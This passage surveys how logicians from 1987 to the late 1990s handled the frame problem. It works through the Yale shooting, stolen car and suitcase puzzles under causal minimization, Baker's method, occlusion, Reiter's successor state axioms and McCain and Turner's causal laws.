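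Another reply is to use a separate method for explanation. Shanahan stated the idea in the title of a 1989 paper, *Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction*. Abduction means looking for hypotheses that, together with what is already known, would imply the observation. In the murder mystery, the hypothesis that the gun was loaded implies, by ordinary projection, that Fred is dead in S2, while the hypothesis that it was unloaded does not. For the car, a theft in any of the three intervals explains the observation equally well, so the time of the theft remains undetermined. An example program on the SWI-Prolog website encodes Kautz's car puzzle as an abduction problem.

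Abduction gives the right answers to both puzzles, but someone must first decide which hypotheses it may use. If "Fred died of something during the wait" is allowed, it explains his death just as well as "the gun was loaded" does, and one needs a reason to prefer the gun. Schubert, in *Explanation Closure* (1994), questioned whether explanation needs a method separate from deduction. He granted that reasoning from results to causes tends to leave more alternatives open than reasoning from causes to results. But he attributed the resistance to explaining by deduction to deep-seated prejudice, perhaps inherited from philosophers' accounts of explanation.

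Later researchers faced the same choice when they blocked backward inference in other ways. In 1997 Hudson Turner avoided the unwanted Yale extension in default logic by replacing implications with one-way inference rules, which do not allow a reasoner to infer from the victim's survival that the gun was unloaded. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, objected that some observations require this kind of inference. If a gun that was loaded before a wait turns out to be unloaded afterwards, or if the victim of a loaded gun turns out to be alive, the reasoner has to work out which earlier assumption was wrong.

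## Repairs based on causes and on comparing states, 1987–1994

Kautz had suspected that a logic could not handle persistence properly without a theory of causation. From 1987, several researchers wrote causes into their axioms. White explains the appeal of this approach with the unexpected Yale history, in which the gun becomes unloaded on its own. Nothing in that history explains why the gun is unloaded, even though the history does not contain too many changes. Andrew Baker of Stanford found a different repair, which keeps McCarthy's inertia axiom but changes how models are compared.

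### Minimizing causes

In 1987, Lifschitz's *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* and Haugh's *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection* proposed minimizing what actions cause instead of what changes. Neither method needed a special ordering by time. Lifschitz used only simple forms of circumscription and applied his method to the Yale shooting problem and to a blocks world with moving and painting, like the one where McCarthy's conjecture had failed.

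In the notation that Baker and Ginsberg use to describe the method, the Yale axioms include

causes(load, loaded, true)

causes(shoot, alive, false)

where shooting has its effect only if the gun is loaded. A further axiom allows a fluent to change only when the action performed causes the change. Circumscription then keeps the list of causes as short as possible.

The predicate "causes" takes no situation as an argument, and this eliminates the unexpected model. Under McCarthy's axioms, a history can avoid the exception at the shot if the gun becomes unloaded earlier. Here, the rule that shooting kills is on the list of causal rules in every model, whether or not Fred dies. A history in which the gun becomes unloaded still has that rule and needs an extra one, that waiting unloads the gun. Its list contains every rule on the expected model's list plus this one, so it is not minimal.

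Causal minimization also solves the Stanford murder mystery, in which Fred is found dead after a shot and a wait. It concludes that the gun was loaded, because the existing rule then explains his death. If the gun was unloaded, explaining his death would require a new rule under which waiting or firing an unloaded gun can kill.

The stolen car problem is harder. Suppose the owner's only known actions are several waits, and the car is gone at the end. The shortest addition to the list is that waiting causes parked cars to disappear. Unless the rule has another condition, it applies to every wait, so the car disappears during the first one. This logic therefore places the theft in the first interval, with no more evidence than Kautz's logic has for placing it in the last.

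Haugh distinguished two versions of causal minimization. Minimizing determined causes gives the ordinary kind of persistence, while minimizing potential causes gives a considerably different kind that still works for temporal projection. Haugh also identified classes of scenarios that causal minimization handles correctly but chronological minimization does not.

According to Baker and Ginsberg, Hanks and McDermott objected that these descriptions of causality were not intuitive, while nonmonotonic logics were supposed to let people write down intuitive statements such as the inertia axiom. But Hanks and McDermott's own third axiom already stated by hand that firing a loaded gun is an exception for Alive, so listing causes does not take much more work. Indirect effects are a more serious difficulty. If "dead" is added as a separate fluent, defined as the opposite of "alive", and the gun starts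 unloaded, there is a minimal model in which loading the gun kills Fred.

### Evidence and motive

Judea Pearl made a more general argument about defaults in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1988). Suppose a reasoner has the defaults "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it rained". Both are sensible, but together they imply that it rained because the sprinkler was on. Pearl attributed this error to combining two kinds of default. The sprinkler default goes from a cause to its effect, while the rain default treats an effect as evidence for a cause. He proposed labelling defaults as causal or evidential, and blocking an evidential default when its premise is expected only because of some other cause.

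Accepting the unexpected Yale model involves a similar mistake, since it means inferring that the gun is unloaded from a survival that nobody has observed. Pearl's distinction still allows backward reasoning from actual observations, which Vo and Foo later found missing from one-way rules. However, it requires someone to label every default correctly.

Lynn Andrea Stein and Morgenstern developed motivated action theory, published in full in 1994. It prefers models in which events are motivated, meaning that the story and the general rules require them to occur. In the Yale story, the loading and the shot are motivated because the story includes them. For the gun to become unloaded during the wait, someone would have to unload it, and nothing in the story requires that. The theory therefore prefers the model in which nobody unloads the gun and Fred dies.

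If the story adds that Fred survived, a reasoner has to assume that the gun was unloaded at some point between the loading and the shot. No time gives a smaller set of unmotivated events than another, so the time stays open, as it should. The same reasoning leaves open when the car was stolen.

The theory depends on having a complete set of rules about effects. Schubert (1994) points out in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* that Morgenstern and Stein concentrated on cases in which the known rules cover every way a change can come about. In his example of a case where they don't, a robot goes to an object x. Under the rule, the robot ends up next to x, but it may also end up next to other things near x, depending on its route. If we treat the rule as complete, we wrongly conclude that the robot is not next to any of them.

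### Baker's repair

Baker published his solution at a conference in 1989 and in a longer article, *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, in 1991. He kept McCarthy's inertia axiom and the minimization of abnormality, but changed which parts of a model stay fixed when two models are compared.

Hanks and McDermott compare models that differ in whether the gun is loaded in S2, the situation after the wait. Baker instead compares models that have the same fluents true in each situation but differ in which situation each action leads to. He adds an axiom that every consistent combination of fluents is true in some situation.

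With these changes, one can turn the unexpected Yale model into a better one:

1. In the unexpected model, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded in S1. Waiting leads from S1 to a situation in which the gun is unloaded, so there is an exception for Loaded.
2. The model also contains an exception for shooting in S1. Nobody fires there, but the axiom about shooting applies to every situation with a loaded gun.
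3. Now let waiting in S1 lead back to S1. This changes no fact about any situation, and it removes the exception for Loaded.
4. The shot is now fired in S1 and kills Fred. The exception for this was already in the model, so nothing has been added.

The new model's exceptions are a proper subset of the unexpected model's, so the unexpected model is not minimal. Under Hanks and McDermott's comparison, step 3 would have required making the gun loaded in S2, and the shot would then have created a new exception there.

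The reviewer of their journal paper had reached the same result by defining a situation as only the facts that hold in it. Baker's method does not need that definition, because waiting could also lead to a different situation with the same facts, as long as shooting there is already an exception, which the axiom about shooting ensures.

Baker and Ginsberg soon simplified the method. They observed that if a situation is identified by the actions that led to it, minimizing exceptions over situations means minimizing them over histories, but they thought that whether something is abnormal should not depend on how the situation arose. They therefore attached exceptions to states, which are combinations of fluent values such as "alive and loaded". This let them leave the results of actions fixed and keep the usual assumption that different names refer to different things. Baker's original version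 conflicts with that assumption because "S1" and "the result of waiting in S1" may name the same situation.

When this version is applied to the murder mystery, the existence axiom guarantees a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting in that situation is an exception in every model.

| History | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| The shot kills him | shooting when alive and loaded |
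| He dies during the wait | shooting when alive and loaded; waiting when alive and unloaded |
| He dies at the shot for no reason | shooting when alive and loaded; shooting when alive and unloaded |

Only the first history is minimal, so the gun was loaded. This result depends on the existence axiom. Without it, there could be a model in which Fred is never alive while the gun is loaded. If he died during the wait in that model, its only exception would be the one for waiting. Neither this set of exceptions nor the first history's would contain the other, so both models would be minimal and whether the gun was loaded would remain undetermined.

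The axiom also helps with the hiding turkey, a puzzle from Sandewall's collection that Schubert describes. A turkey may be deaf. If it can hear, it hides when someone loads the gun, and a shot cannot kill a hidden turkey. The right conclusion is that the turkey is either deaf and dead or hearing and alive. Kautz's ordering instead selects the history with the later change, in which the turkey is deaf and dies. In Baker's method, every model contains a situation with a hearing turkey in the open, where loading the gun makes it hide. Assuming that the turkey in the story is deaf therefore doesn't avoid any exceptions, so both outcomes remain possible.

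Baker and Ginsberg also tried the method on a blocks world with three blocks and a move that succeeds unless something prevents it. Failed moves are a second kind of exception. The logic has to minimize failures before changes, because assuming that every move fails could otherwise eliminate all change. Before either step, it has to minimize the set of states that count as inconsistent. Two blocks cannot be in the same place, so the existence axiom must not require a situation in which they are.

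With the priorities in that order, several conclusions follow without anyone having to write them down. A block that has moved is no longer in its old place, because a block can be in only one place at a time. An attempt to move a block onto itself fails, because no block can be on itself. These results partly answer Hanks and McDermott's complaint that researchers started from the conclusions they wanted.

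### Where Baker's method fails

The user has to specify which fluents make up a complete state. Baker and Ginsberg admitted that this is restrictive, because a planner often has information about only part of a state, for instance that its goal has been achieved. The existence axiom is easy to write for the Yale story, but in general it requires a formula that quantifies over predicates of predicates. Such a formula is third-order, while ordinary circumscription is second-order.

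In 1994 G. Neelakantan Kartha published two counterexamples to Baker's approach. The approach provably gives the expected results for temporal projection when all actions are deterministic, meaning that each has only one possible outcome in any given state. Outside those limits, it is easy to construct cases where it fails.

One puzzle involves an action with more than one possible outcome. Suppose someone spins the cylinder of a revolver that has a bullet in it. Afterwards the gun may or may not be loaded, meaning ready to fire. The obvious axiom, "after a spin the gun is loaded or it is not", is a tautology, so minimizing abnormality implies that a spin never changes anything and a loaded gun always stays loaded.

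A second case involves postdiction. Baker's method correctly leaves open when the stolen car disappeared. In the version with states, the exception is the same whenever the theft happened, because the car was parked and its owner was waiting. But suppose the police return the car and the owner parks it again and waits. Waiting while the car is parked is already an exception, so a second theft would not add one. As a result, the logic no longer implies that the parked car stays where it is, even for a moment.

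### Occlusion and the Russian turkey

In 1991 Sandewall tested the existing logics on about a dozen small scenarios and found what Schubert quotes him as calling "reasons for renewed disappointment". Most of the popular approaches failed some of the scenarios, and Sandewall thought the situation only marginally better than in 1986. One of his tests was the Russian turkey shoot, which adds a spin of the chamber to the Yale story. Someone loads the gun between times 4 and 6, spins the chamber between 7 and 9, and fires at the turkey between 10 and 12. A logic should conclude neither that the turkey dies nor that it survives.

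Schubert also points out that if a narrator of the original Yale story adds that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the shot, readers stop assuming that the gun is still loaded. The added sentence is a tautology, and in any reasonable logic, adding a tautology cannot remove a conclusion. What the sentence suggests to a reader must therefore be written as a separate premise.

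Sandewall did this for actions with a device called occlusion. An action occludes a fluent while it may be affecting it, and inertia does not apply to an occluded fluent. Writing Occ(t, f) for "f is occluded at t" and ↔ for "if and only if", inertia becomes

¬Occ(t+1, f) → (Hold(t+1, f) ↔ Hold(t, f))

The axioms about actions specify which fluents each action occludes and what must be true when it ends:

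| Times | Action | Occluded fluents | When the action ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | load | Loaded | the gun is loaded |
| 7–9 | spin | Loaded | the gun may or may not be loaded |
| 10–12 | fire | Alive and Loaded, if the gun was loaded | the turkey is dead if the gun was loaded, and otherwise alive |

The logic first uses these axioms to determine when each fluent is occluded, assuming no more occlusion than they require. It then applies inertia everywhere else. Nothing occludes Loaded between times 6 and 7, so the gun is still loaded when the spin begins. After the spin there are two possible histories, one in which the gun is loaded and the turkey dies, and one in which the gun is unloaded and the turkey survives. Neither is preferred, because a change in an occluded fluent does not count against a history.

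Replacing the spin with a wait gives the Yale shooting problem. Waiting occludes nothing, so inertia rules out the history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

Adding an axiom in McCarthy's notation that makes every spin an exception for Loaded would have much the same effect. Inertia would then not apply to Loaded during a spin, so both outcomes would be possible. Occlusion applies this idea to every action. It separates whether a fluent is allowed to change from whether it does change, while McCarthy's original approach treated both as abnormality to be minimized. It also covers actions that take time. While someone is loading the gun, the logic leaves open whether it is loaded at time 5 and requires only that it be loaded by time 6.

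For postdiction, Sandewall combined occlusion with a technique called filtering, which first derives the possible histories from the actions alone and then discards those that conflict with later observations. The murder mystery has two possible histories. In one, the gun was loaded and the shot killed Fred; in the other, it was unloaded and he survived. Observing that Fred is dead eliminates the second. The observation cannot add a history in which he dies during the wait, because waiting does not occlude Alive.

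Filtering has difficulty with events that the axioms do not allow for. In Sandewall's version of the stolen car problem, as Schubert presents it, the owner leaves the car in a garage on two successive nights. If leaving the car overnight occludes the owner's possession of it, the theft may have happened on either night, which is the correct result. But if no action occludes possession, the car cannot disappear, so finding it gone contradicts every history. The early logic that Schubert describes avoids this contradiction by allowing fluents that are not occluded to change, but postponing those changes as long as possible. This again places the theft at the last possible moment, as in Kautz's example.

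*Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* reports that PMON, a logic based on occlusion, is correct for a broad class of scenarios, but only if actions have no indirect effects. The table shows how each repair handles the puzzles discussed so far.

| Repair | Puzzles passed | Puzzles failed |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing change (Kautz) | Yale shooting | stolen car; murder mystery; hiding turkey |
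| Minimizing causes (Lifschitz, Haugh) | Yale shooting; murder mystery | Yale shooting with "dead" as a separate fluent; stolen car, if the new rule has no further condition |
| Motivated action theory (Morgenstern and Stein) | Yale shooting; stolen car | the robot that ends up next to other objects |
| Comparing states (Baker) | Yale shooting, also with "dead" as a separate fluent; murder mystery; hiding turkey; stolen car | Russian turkey, unless an axiom makes every spin an exception; the car parked again after a theft |
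| Occlusion with filtering (Sandewall) | Yale shooting; murder mystery; Russian turkey; stolen car, if the axioms allow for theft | stolen car, if they do not; Yale shooting with "dead" as a separate fluent that no action occludes |

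## Explanation closure and successor state axioms

The repairs to nonmonotonic logic all select among the models of a set of axioms, but by different criteria. Lifschitz describes a group of researchers who instead stayed in classical logic and added axioms that rule out the unwanted histories, so they needed no preference among models.

### Listing what could explain a change

Andrew Haas made the first such proposal at the 1987 workshop where Lifschitz presented his causal minimization. If a robot is holding an object in one situation and not in the next, Haas wrote, then the action in between was putting the object down. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, extended the method and called such statements explanation closure axioms, because they list every action that could explain a given change. One of Schubert's examples, slightly simplified,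 is

Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = PutDown(x) ∨ a = Drop(x)

Suppose the robot carries a box across the room. If it no longer had the box afterwards, walking would have to be the same action as putting the box down or dropping it. Another axiom states that actions with different names are different actions, so the robot still has the box.

A frame axiom covers one action and one fluent, whereas the closure axiom for holding covers every action that doesn't affect holding, without naming any of them. The closure axiom is also easier to adapt to a world where several things happen at once. If the robot can drop a box while walking, the frame axiom "walking leaves the robot holding what it held" is false. The closure axiom needs only a small change: if the robot stops holding something, whatever happened must have included dropping it or putting it down.

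Schubert also thought that people know such lists anyway. When asked why the grass is wet, they immediately suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow.

He used closure axioms to justify the STRIPS shortcut of keeping every formula that an action's lists do not mention. For a small robot world, he proved that if one looks up the most recent recorded value to find out whether the robot is holding something, the answer follows deductively from the axioms. Nilsson and Fikes had called their procedure extra-logical, but in this case ordinary logic supports it.

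### Compiling the effects

Haas and Schubert wrote their closure axioms by hand. Pednault's *ADL* (1989) gave the effects of actions a regular form, stating for each action the conditions under which it makes a fluent true and those under which it makes the fluent false. Reiter combined the two ideas in 1991, so that a program could compute the closure axioms from the effect axioms. The procedure below follows Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003), applied here to the version of the Yale shooting story in which firing also empties the gun.

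The effect axioms, for every situation s, are

1. Loaded(result(Load, s))
2. ¬Loaded(result(Shoot, s))
3. Loaded(s) → ¬Alive(result(Shoot, s))

The first step is to replace the names of the actions by a variable a and collect the axioms for each fluent:

a = Load → Loaded(result(a, s))

a = Shoot → ¬Loaded(result(a, s))

a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s) → ¬Alive(result(a, s))

Every fluent F has a condition P under which an action a makes it true and a condition N under which a makes it false. For Loaded, P is "a = Load" and N is "a = Shoot". For Alive, N is "a = Shoot and the gun is loaded", and P is never satisfied, because no action brings Fred back to life.

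The second step is to assume that these are the only ways in which the fluents can change. This gives the closure axioms:

¬Loaded(s) ∧ Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Load

Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Shoot

Alive(s) ∧ ¬Alive(result(a, s)) → a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s)

¬Alive(s) → ¬Alive(result(a, s))

The last step combines the effect axioms and closure axioms for each fluent into a single equivalence, which Reiter called a successor state axiom:

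F(result(a, s)) ↔ P ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N)

A fluent holds after an action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false. For the left-to-right direction, suppose F holds after the action. Then N was not satisfied, because otherwise the effect axiom would have made F false. If F held before, the second half of the formula is therefore true. If it did not, the closure axiom implies P. For the right-to-left direction, if P is satisfied, F holds afterward by the effect axiom. If F held before and N is not satisfied, F still holds by the closure axiom. Recovering the original axioms from the equivalence also requires that no action satisfy P and N at once.

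For the Yale story the result is two axioms:

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The proof that Fred dies takes three lines, with S1, S2 and S3 again standing for the situations after the loading, the wait and the shot:

1. The gun is loaded in S1, because the action was Load.
2. The gun is loaded in S2, because it was loaded in S1 and Wait ≠ Shoot.
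3. Fred is not alive in S3, because the action was Shoot and the gun was loaded in S2.

The history in which the gun unloads itself is no longer a model. In that history, the gun is loaded before the wait and unloaded after it, so the closure axiom would imply that the wait was a shot, but waiting and shooting are different actions.

Since the axioms are equivalences, they also support reasoning backwards in time. In the Stanford murder mystery, Fred is alive in S0 and dead after a shot and a wait. The wait cannot have killed him, so he was already dead after the shot, and the axiom for Alive then implies that the gun was loaded in S0.

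### Fewer axioms, and reasoning back from a goal

With 20 actions and 50 fluents, where each action changes two fluents, the original situation calculus needed 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms. Reiter's method needs 50 successor state axioms. These are short because each mentions only the actions that affect its fluent, an average of less than one action per axiom. Stating that differently named actions are different would take 190 sentences if every pair were written out, but a single schema covers them all. Adding another action that changes two fluents adds a clause to each of two axioms, whereas the original approach required 48 more frame axioms.

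Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that Reiter considered quantification over actions the key to this saving. The phrase "for every action a" lets one axiom cover all irrelevant actions, including any added later.

The equivalences also turn goal regression, which Waldinger had used to repair blocks-world plans, into a method of proof. To find out whether a plan achieves a goal, one replaces each fluent after the last action by the right-hand side of its axiom, simplifies, and repeats this until only the initial situation is left. Take the plan of waiting and then firing, with Fred's death as the goal:

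1. The goal is ¬Alive(result(Shoot, result(Wait, S0))).
2. The axiom for Alive turns this into ¬Alive(result(Wait, S0)) ∨ Loaded(result(Wait, S0)), since firing leaves Fred dead exactly if he was dead already or the gun was loaded.
3. Waiting changes neither fluent, so this becomes ¬Alive(S0) ∨ Loaded(S0).

The plan therefore works if and only if the gun is loaded at the start or Fred is already dead. If the plan begins with loading the gun, the formula is true in any initial situation. According to Schubert, Reiter proved the method sound and complete. A planner can thus answer questions about the future by checking formulas about the initial situation alone.

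### Schubert's run through the test suite

In 1994 Schubert tried explanation closure on the dozen or so scenarios that Sandewall had collected to expose faults in nonmonotonic logics. He used a notation with explicit times, which does not imply that the actions in the story are the only ones, so he added what he called action closure axioms, which list all the relevant actions. In the Yale story, for example, the gunman loads between times 4 and 6, fires between 10 and 12, and does nothing else. The table gives the results for several other scenarios.

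| Scenario | Correct conclusion | Premises that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian turkey | open whether the turkey dies | spinning is listed among the actions that can load or unload the gun, but has no effect axiom |
| Stolen car, left in a garage on two nights | stolen on one of the two nights | the owner can lose the car only by leaving it overnight |
| Walking turkey | not walking after the shot | whatever walks is alive |
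| Hiding turkey | deaf and dead, or hearing and alive | only hiding makes a turkey hidden, and only a hearing turkey hides |
| Potato put in a car's tailpipe at an unknown time of day | open whether the car starts at 1:30 p.m. | the car starts exactly if the tailpipe is clear |
| Tailpipe unblocked and car started, in unknown order | the car starts exactly if the unblocking came first | only unplugging clears the tailpipe |

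Schubert obtained the expected conclusions by ordinary deduction in every case except one, in which someone tries to start a car, there is usually no potato in the tailpipe, and one should conclude that the car will start. First-order logic cannot express "usually", so Schubert used the statistical premise that the tailpipe is clear more than 99% of the time. By counting models, he found that the probability of the car's starting is also above 99%. Staying within classical logic would have required assuming outright that the tailpipe was clear and that nobody blocked it.

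The record is much better than that of the nonmonotonic logics Sandewall had tested, but the comparison is not quite fair. Those logics were supposed to infer which facts persist, while Schubert largely wrote this information into the premises, as he openly acknowledged. For a blocks world from Lifschitz, he did not write out the axioms because they would have asserted exactly what Lifschitz set out to prove by circumscription. He granted that circumscription would be preferable if it reliably gave the right persistence in every domain.

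In the "stuffy room" scenario, a robot moves objects on and off two ventilation ducts, and the draughts may shift other objects. Schubert worked out which models an earlier researcher, Marianne Winslett, had wanted for this room, and then wrote closure axioms to describe them. Hanks and McDermott's complaint about starting from the desired conclusion plainly applies to this method. It applies less to the axiom that only certain actions can unload a gun, because anyone who knows about guns could write that axiom without having seen the puzzle.

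Schubert also argued that some expected answers depend on knowledge that the puzzles leave out. In one puzzle, a motorcycle reaches a ferry landing at about time 100. If it arrives before time 100, it boards the ferry, and if it is on board at 105, it is in Jutland at 110. The expected conclusion is that at 110 it is either in Jutland or still at the landing. Schubert could derive this only by adding that a motorcycle leaves a ferry by disembarking.

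He then told a story of the same form about Albert, who arrives hungry at a restaurant at about time 100. If Albert is early, he gets a table at once, and if he is seated and still hungry at 105, he has eaten by 110. Nobody would conclude that at 110 he either has eaten or is still in the foyer, since he may have got a table late or gone home. A logic that gives the expected answer for the ferry from the form of the story alone will give a wrong answer for Albert.

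### Where the compilation fails

The title of Reiter's 1991 paper describes its method as "a simple solution (sometimes)". This mechanical method has stricter requirements than Schubert's handwritten axioms because it assumes that the effect axioms state every way a fluent can change. If no axiom mentions theft, finding a parked car gone contradicts the compiled axioms, which is the same difficulty that filtering has.

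Each effect axiom must also say that a definite fluent becomes true or false under a definite condition. Brachman and Levesque give the example of flipping a coin, after which either heads or tails is showing. Neither this example nor the spin in the Russian turkey puzzle fits the required form. Schubert could handle the spin because he stated effects and explanations separately, so he could say that a spin might unload the gun without saying when it does.

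Schubert had made this point in 1990 with the example of a robot that may end up next to things other than the object it goes to. He remarked that the robot shouldn't assume it will stay clear of a neighbouring window if the blinds are open and there is a sniper across the street. He therefore used an axiom that gives only a necessary condition: the robot comes to be next to something only by going to an object that is not far from that thing.

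Indirect effects do not fit easily either. Suppose we add "dead" to the Yale story as a separate fluent, with the axiom that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. No effect axiom mentions Dead, so the compilation produces

Dead(result(a, s)) ↔ Dead(s)

Fred is not dead at the start, so he is not dead after the shot, but the axiom for Alive implies that he is dead, so the theory is inconsistent. One can avoid this by also writing an effect axiom for Dead, or by stating changes in only one of the two fluents and letting the other follow from the equivalence. Schubert took the second approach, with axioms that describe how the turkey becomes dead and so imply that it is not alive. In either case, someone has to notice the dependence between the fluents before compiling.

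Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that successor state axioms solve the frame problem as far as writing them goes, but distinguishes this from the inferential frame problem, which is the work of drawing conclusions from the axioms. To carry 50 fluents through ten actions, a program has to apply an axiom 500 times, even if the actions change only 20 values. STRIPS avoids this work by leaving the unchanged values on its list.

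### A solution, or a default moved elsewhere

Many researchers regarded the matter as settled. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues write in their survey that the approaches that minimize change were complex and missed some conclusions, but that "the situation changed" when Reiter published his monotonic solution. By 1997, GOLOG, a programming language built on successor state axioms, was controlling a robot. Lifschitz recalls that explanation closure had made the complicated theory of defaults and extensions look unnecessary for the frame problem.

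One can object that the default is still there, in the second step of the compilation. Hayes's gun with the acetone wick, which stops being ready to fire if one waits too long, shows where. Suppose we learn that the gun in the Yale story is of this kind, and write

¬Loaded(result(Wait, s))

If we add this sentence to the finished successor state axioms, the theory contradicts itself, because it already implies that the gun is loaded after the wait. We have to add it to the effect axioms and compile again:

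Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot ∧ a ≠ Wait)

Fred now survives, so adding one more effect axiom has removed the conclusion that he dies. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when a new axiom can remove an old conclusion in this way. The deduction uses classical logic, but the step from "these are the known effects" to "these are all the effects" happens outside it.

Some researchers who started from nonmonotonic logics reached much the same axioms. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* uses a form of circumscription that reduces to predicate completion, which replaces "if" with "if and only if". In *Ontologies of Actions and Change*, a discussion that Sandewall edited in 1997, Geffner maintained that suitable circumscription, Sandewall's method and predicate completion all express the same idea, that rules about actions specify which changes of state are possible and observations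 then eliminate some of the histories.

One objection to closure axioms is that they need revision whenever the world turns out to be richer than expected. Schubert replied that effect axioms do too. For example, "Painting a wall changes its colour" fails if the paint has dried out, yet hardly anyone hesitates to write it. He was content to reason from premises that are certain enough for practical purposes and to correct them when they prove wrong.

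That is a reasonable policy for a fixed domain whose author knows the actions well. It is less convenient for a machine that keeps learning, since each new fact may force it to rebuild axioms it has already used. In the 1997 discussion, Michael Gelfond, who worked on logic programming, saw the frame problem as one case of a wider need for a logic in which defaults and exceptions are easy to add. He expected default logics to meet that need better in the long run, but he conceded that classical logic still had the better-developed mathematics and that common sense might turn out to be compatible with it.

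## Indirect effects and the turn to causal laws

Adding "dead" to the Yale story as a separate fluent caused trouble for both Reiter's compilation and the early method of minimizing causes. A shot makes "dead" true only by making "alive" false, and nobody had listed "dead" among the effects of shooting. An indirect effect that follows from dependencies between fluents is called a ramification. Thielscher (1997) gives a longer example in *Ramification and Causality*. Someone flips a switch and a bulb goes out. In the dark, a person runs into a chair, which falls into a television set. The television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

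Descriptions of actions soon become unmanageable if they must include all such consequences. Suppose a main switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb that lights when both switches are closed. Flipping the main switch affects only the bulbs whose second switch is closed, so a complete description of flipping it takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. It is much easier to state once how each bulb depends on its switches and derive the effects of flipping a switch from that.

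### State constraints and the suitcase

In 1988 Ginsberg and David Smith proposed writing such dependencies as state constraints, which are formulas that hold in every possible state. After an action, as little as possible should change. Winslett corrected their definition in the same year. In the version that McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, gives, a state can result from an action if

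1. it satisfies the constraints and the action's direct effects, and
2. no other such state differs from the starting state in only a proper subset of the same fluents.

Suppose that Fred the turkey is alive and walking on a cloudy day, and that the constraint is Walking → Alive. After a fatal shot, Fred is dead and the day is still cloudy. Fred has also stopped walking, which follows from the constraint without a separate rule that shooting stops a turkey from walking.

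In 1995 Fangzhen Lin published an example for which the definition gives a wrong answer. A suitcase has two latches and a spring, and it opens whenever both latches are up:

Up1 ∧ Up2 → Open

At the start latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the lid is closed. Someone lifts latch 2.

| Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Lid | Changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | open | latch 2, lid | minimal |
| down | up | closed | latch 2, latch 1 | minimal |
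| down | up | open | latch 2, latch 1, lid | not minimal |
| up | up | closed | latch 2 | violates the constraint |

The definition allows two outcomes. In one, the suitcase springs open. In the other, lifting the second latch makes the first one drop, and the lid stays shut.

The second outcome is possible because the constraint is logically equivalent to

Up2 ∧ ¬Open → ¬Up1

Both formulas are true in exactly the same states, so accepting one means accepting the other. But the mechanism works in only one direction. Two raised latches release the lid, but a closed lid does not push a latch down. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that the Yale story has the same problem. If the rule "if the gun is loaded, shooting kills the target" could be reversed like an ordinary implication, it would also imply that shooting at a living target unloads the gun and leaves the target alive.

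Minimal change also implies that enticing a dead Fred to walk brings him back to life, because the only state that satisfies both the direct effect and the constraint that anything walking is alive is one in which he is alive. People would conclude instead that a dead turkey cannot be made to walk.

### Lin's "caused" predicate

Lin added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, left unspecified, causes fluent p to have the value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes

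Up1(s) ∧ Up2(s) → Caused(Open, true, s)

Under another axiom, a fluent has whatever value something causes it to have. Circumscription then makes Caused hold as rarely as possible, while the truth values of the fluents stay fixed. Finally, under the inertia axiom, a fluent keeps its old value unless something causes it to have a particular value.

Lifting latch 2 causes it to be up. Nothing causes latch 1 to be up or down, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the lid to be open. The contrapositive of Lin's rule is that if nothing causes the lid to be open, the latches are not both up. This provides no cause for latch 1 to be down, so inertia still keeps it up.

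### A next state that explains itself

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced the constraints with static causal laws. A law φ ⇒ ψ means that whenever φ is true in a state, ψ has a cause in that state. The arrow no longer means "normally", as it did in the Tweety example. One may infer ψ from φ, but not ¬φ from ¬ψ.

Let S be the starting state, E the direct effects of the action and C the set of causal laws. To test whether S′ is a possible next state, one collects the facts that are the same in S and S′, adds E, and draws every conclusion that classical logic and the laws in C allow. S′ passes if it consists of exactly the facts derived in this way:

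S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢꜀ L }

L stands for a fluent or its negation, and ⊢꜀ for inference that may use the laws. As with Reiter's extensions, one guesses an answer and checks whether it is a fixpoint, meaning that it reproduces itself. For the suitcase, the only law is Up1 ∧ Up2 ⇒ Open, and E is "latch 2 up".

| Candidate S′ | Unchanged from S | Derived after adding E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
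| 1 up, 2 up, open | 1 up | 1 up, 2 up, open | passes |
| 1 down, 2 up, closed | closed | 2 up, closed | fails: nothing explains the drop of latch 1 |
| 1 down, 2 up, open | nothing | 2 up | fails: nothing explains latch 1 or the lid |
| 1 up, 2 up, closed | 1 up, closed | a contradiction | fails |

McCain and Turner also proved that if ordinary formulas replace the laws as extra premises, the test selects the same states as Winslett's definition. In the second row of the table, "closed" and "2 up" would then imply "1 down", and the candidate would pass. The wrong answer therefore comes entirely from using the constraint backwards.

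The test also gives the right result for the dead turkey. The law is ¬Alive ⇒ ¬Walking. If Fred is alive in the next state, nothing explains how he came back to life. If he is still dead, the law implies that he is not walking, which contradicts the action's direct effect. No candidate for the next state passes the test, so the action is impossible. The definition therefore implies that Fred must be alive for the action to occur, although nobody wrote that precondition down. Deriving such preconditions is a small part of the qualification problem.

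### Effects in sequence, and the relay

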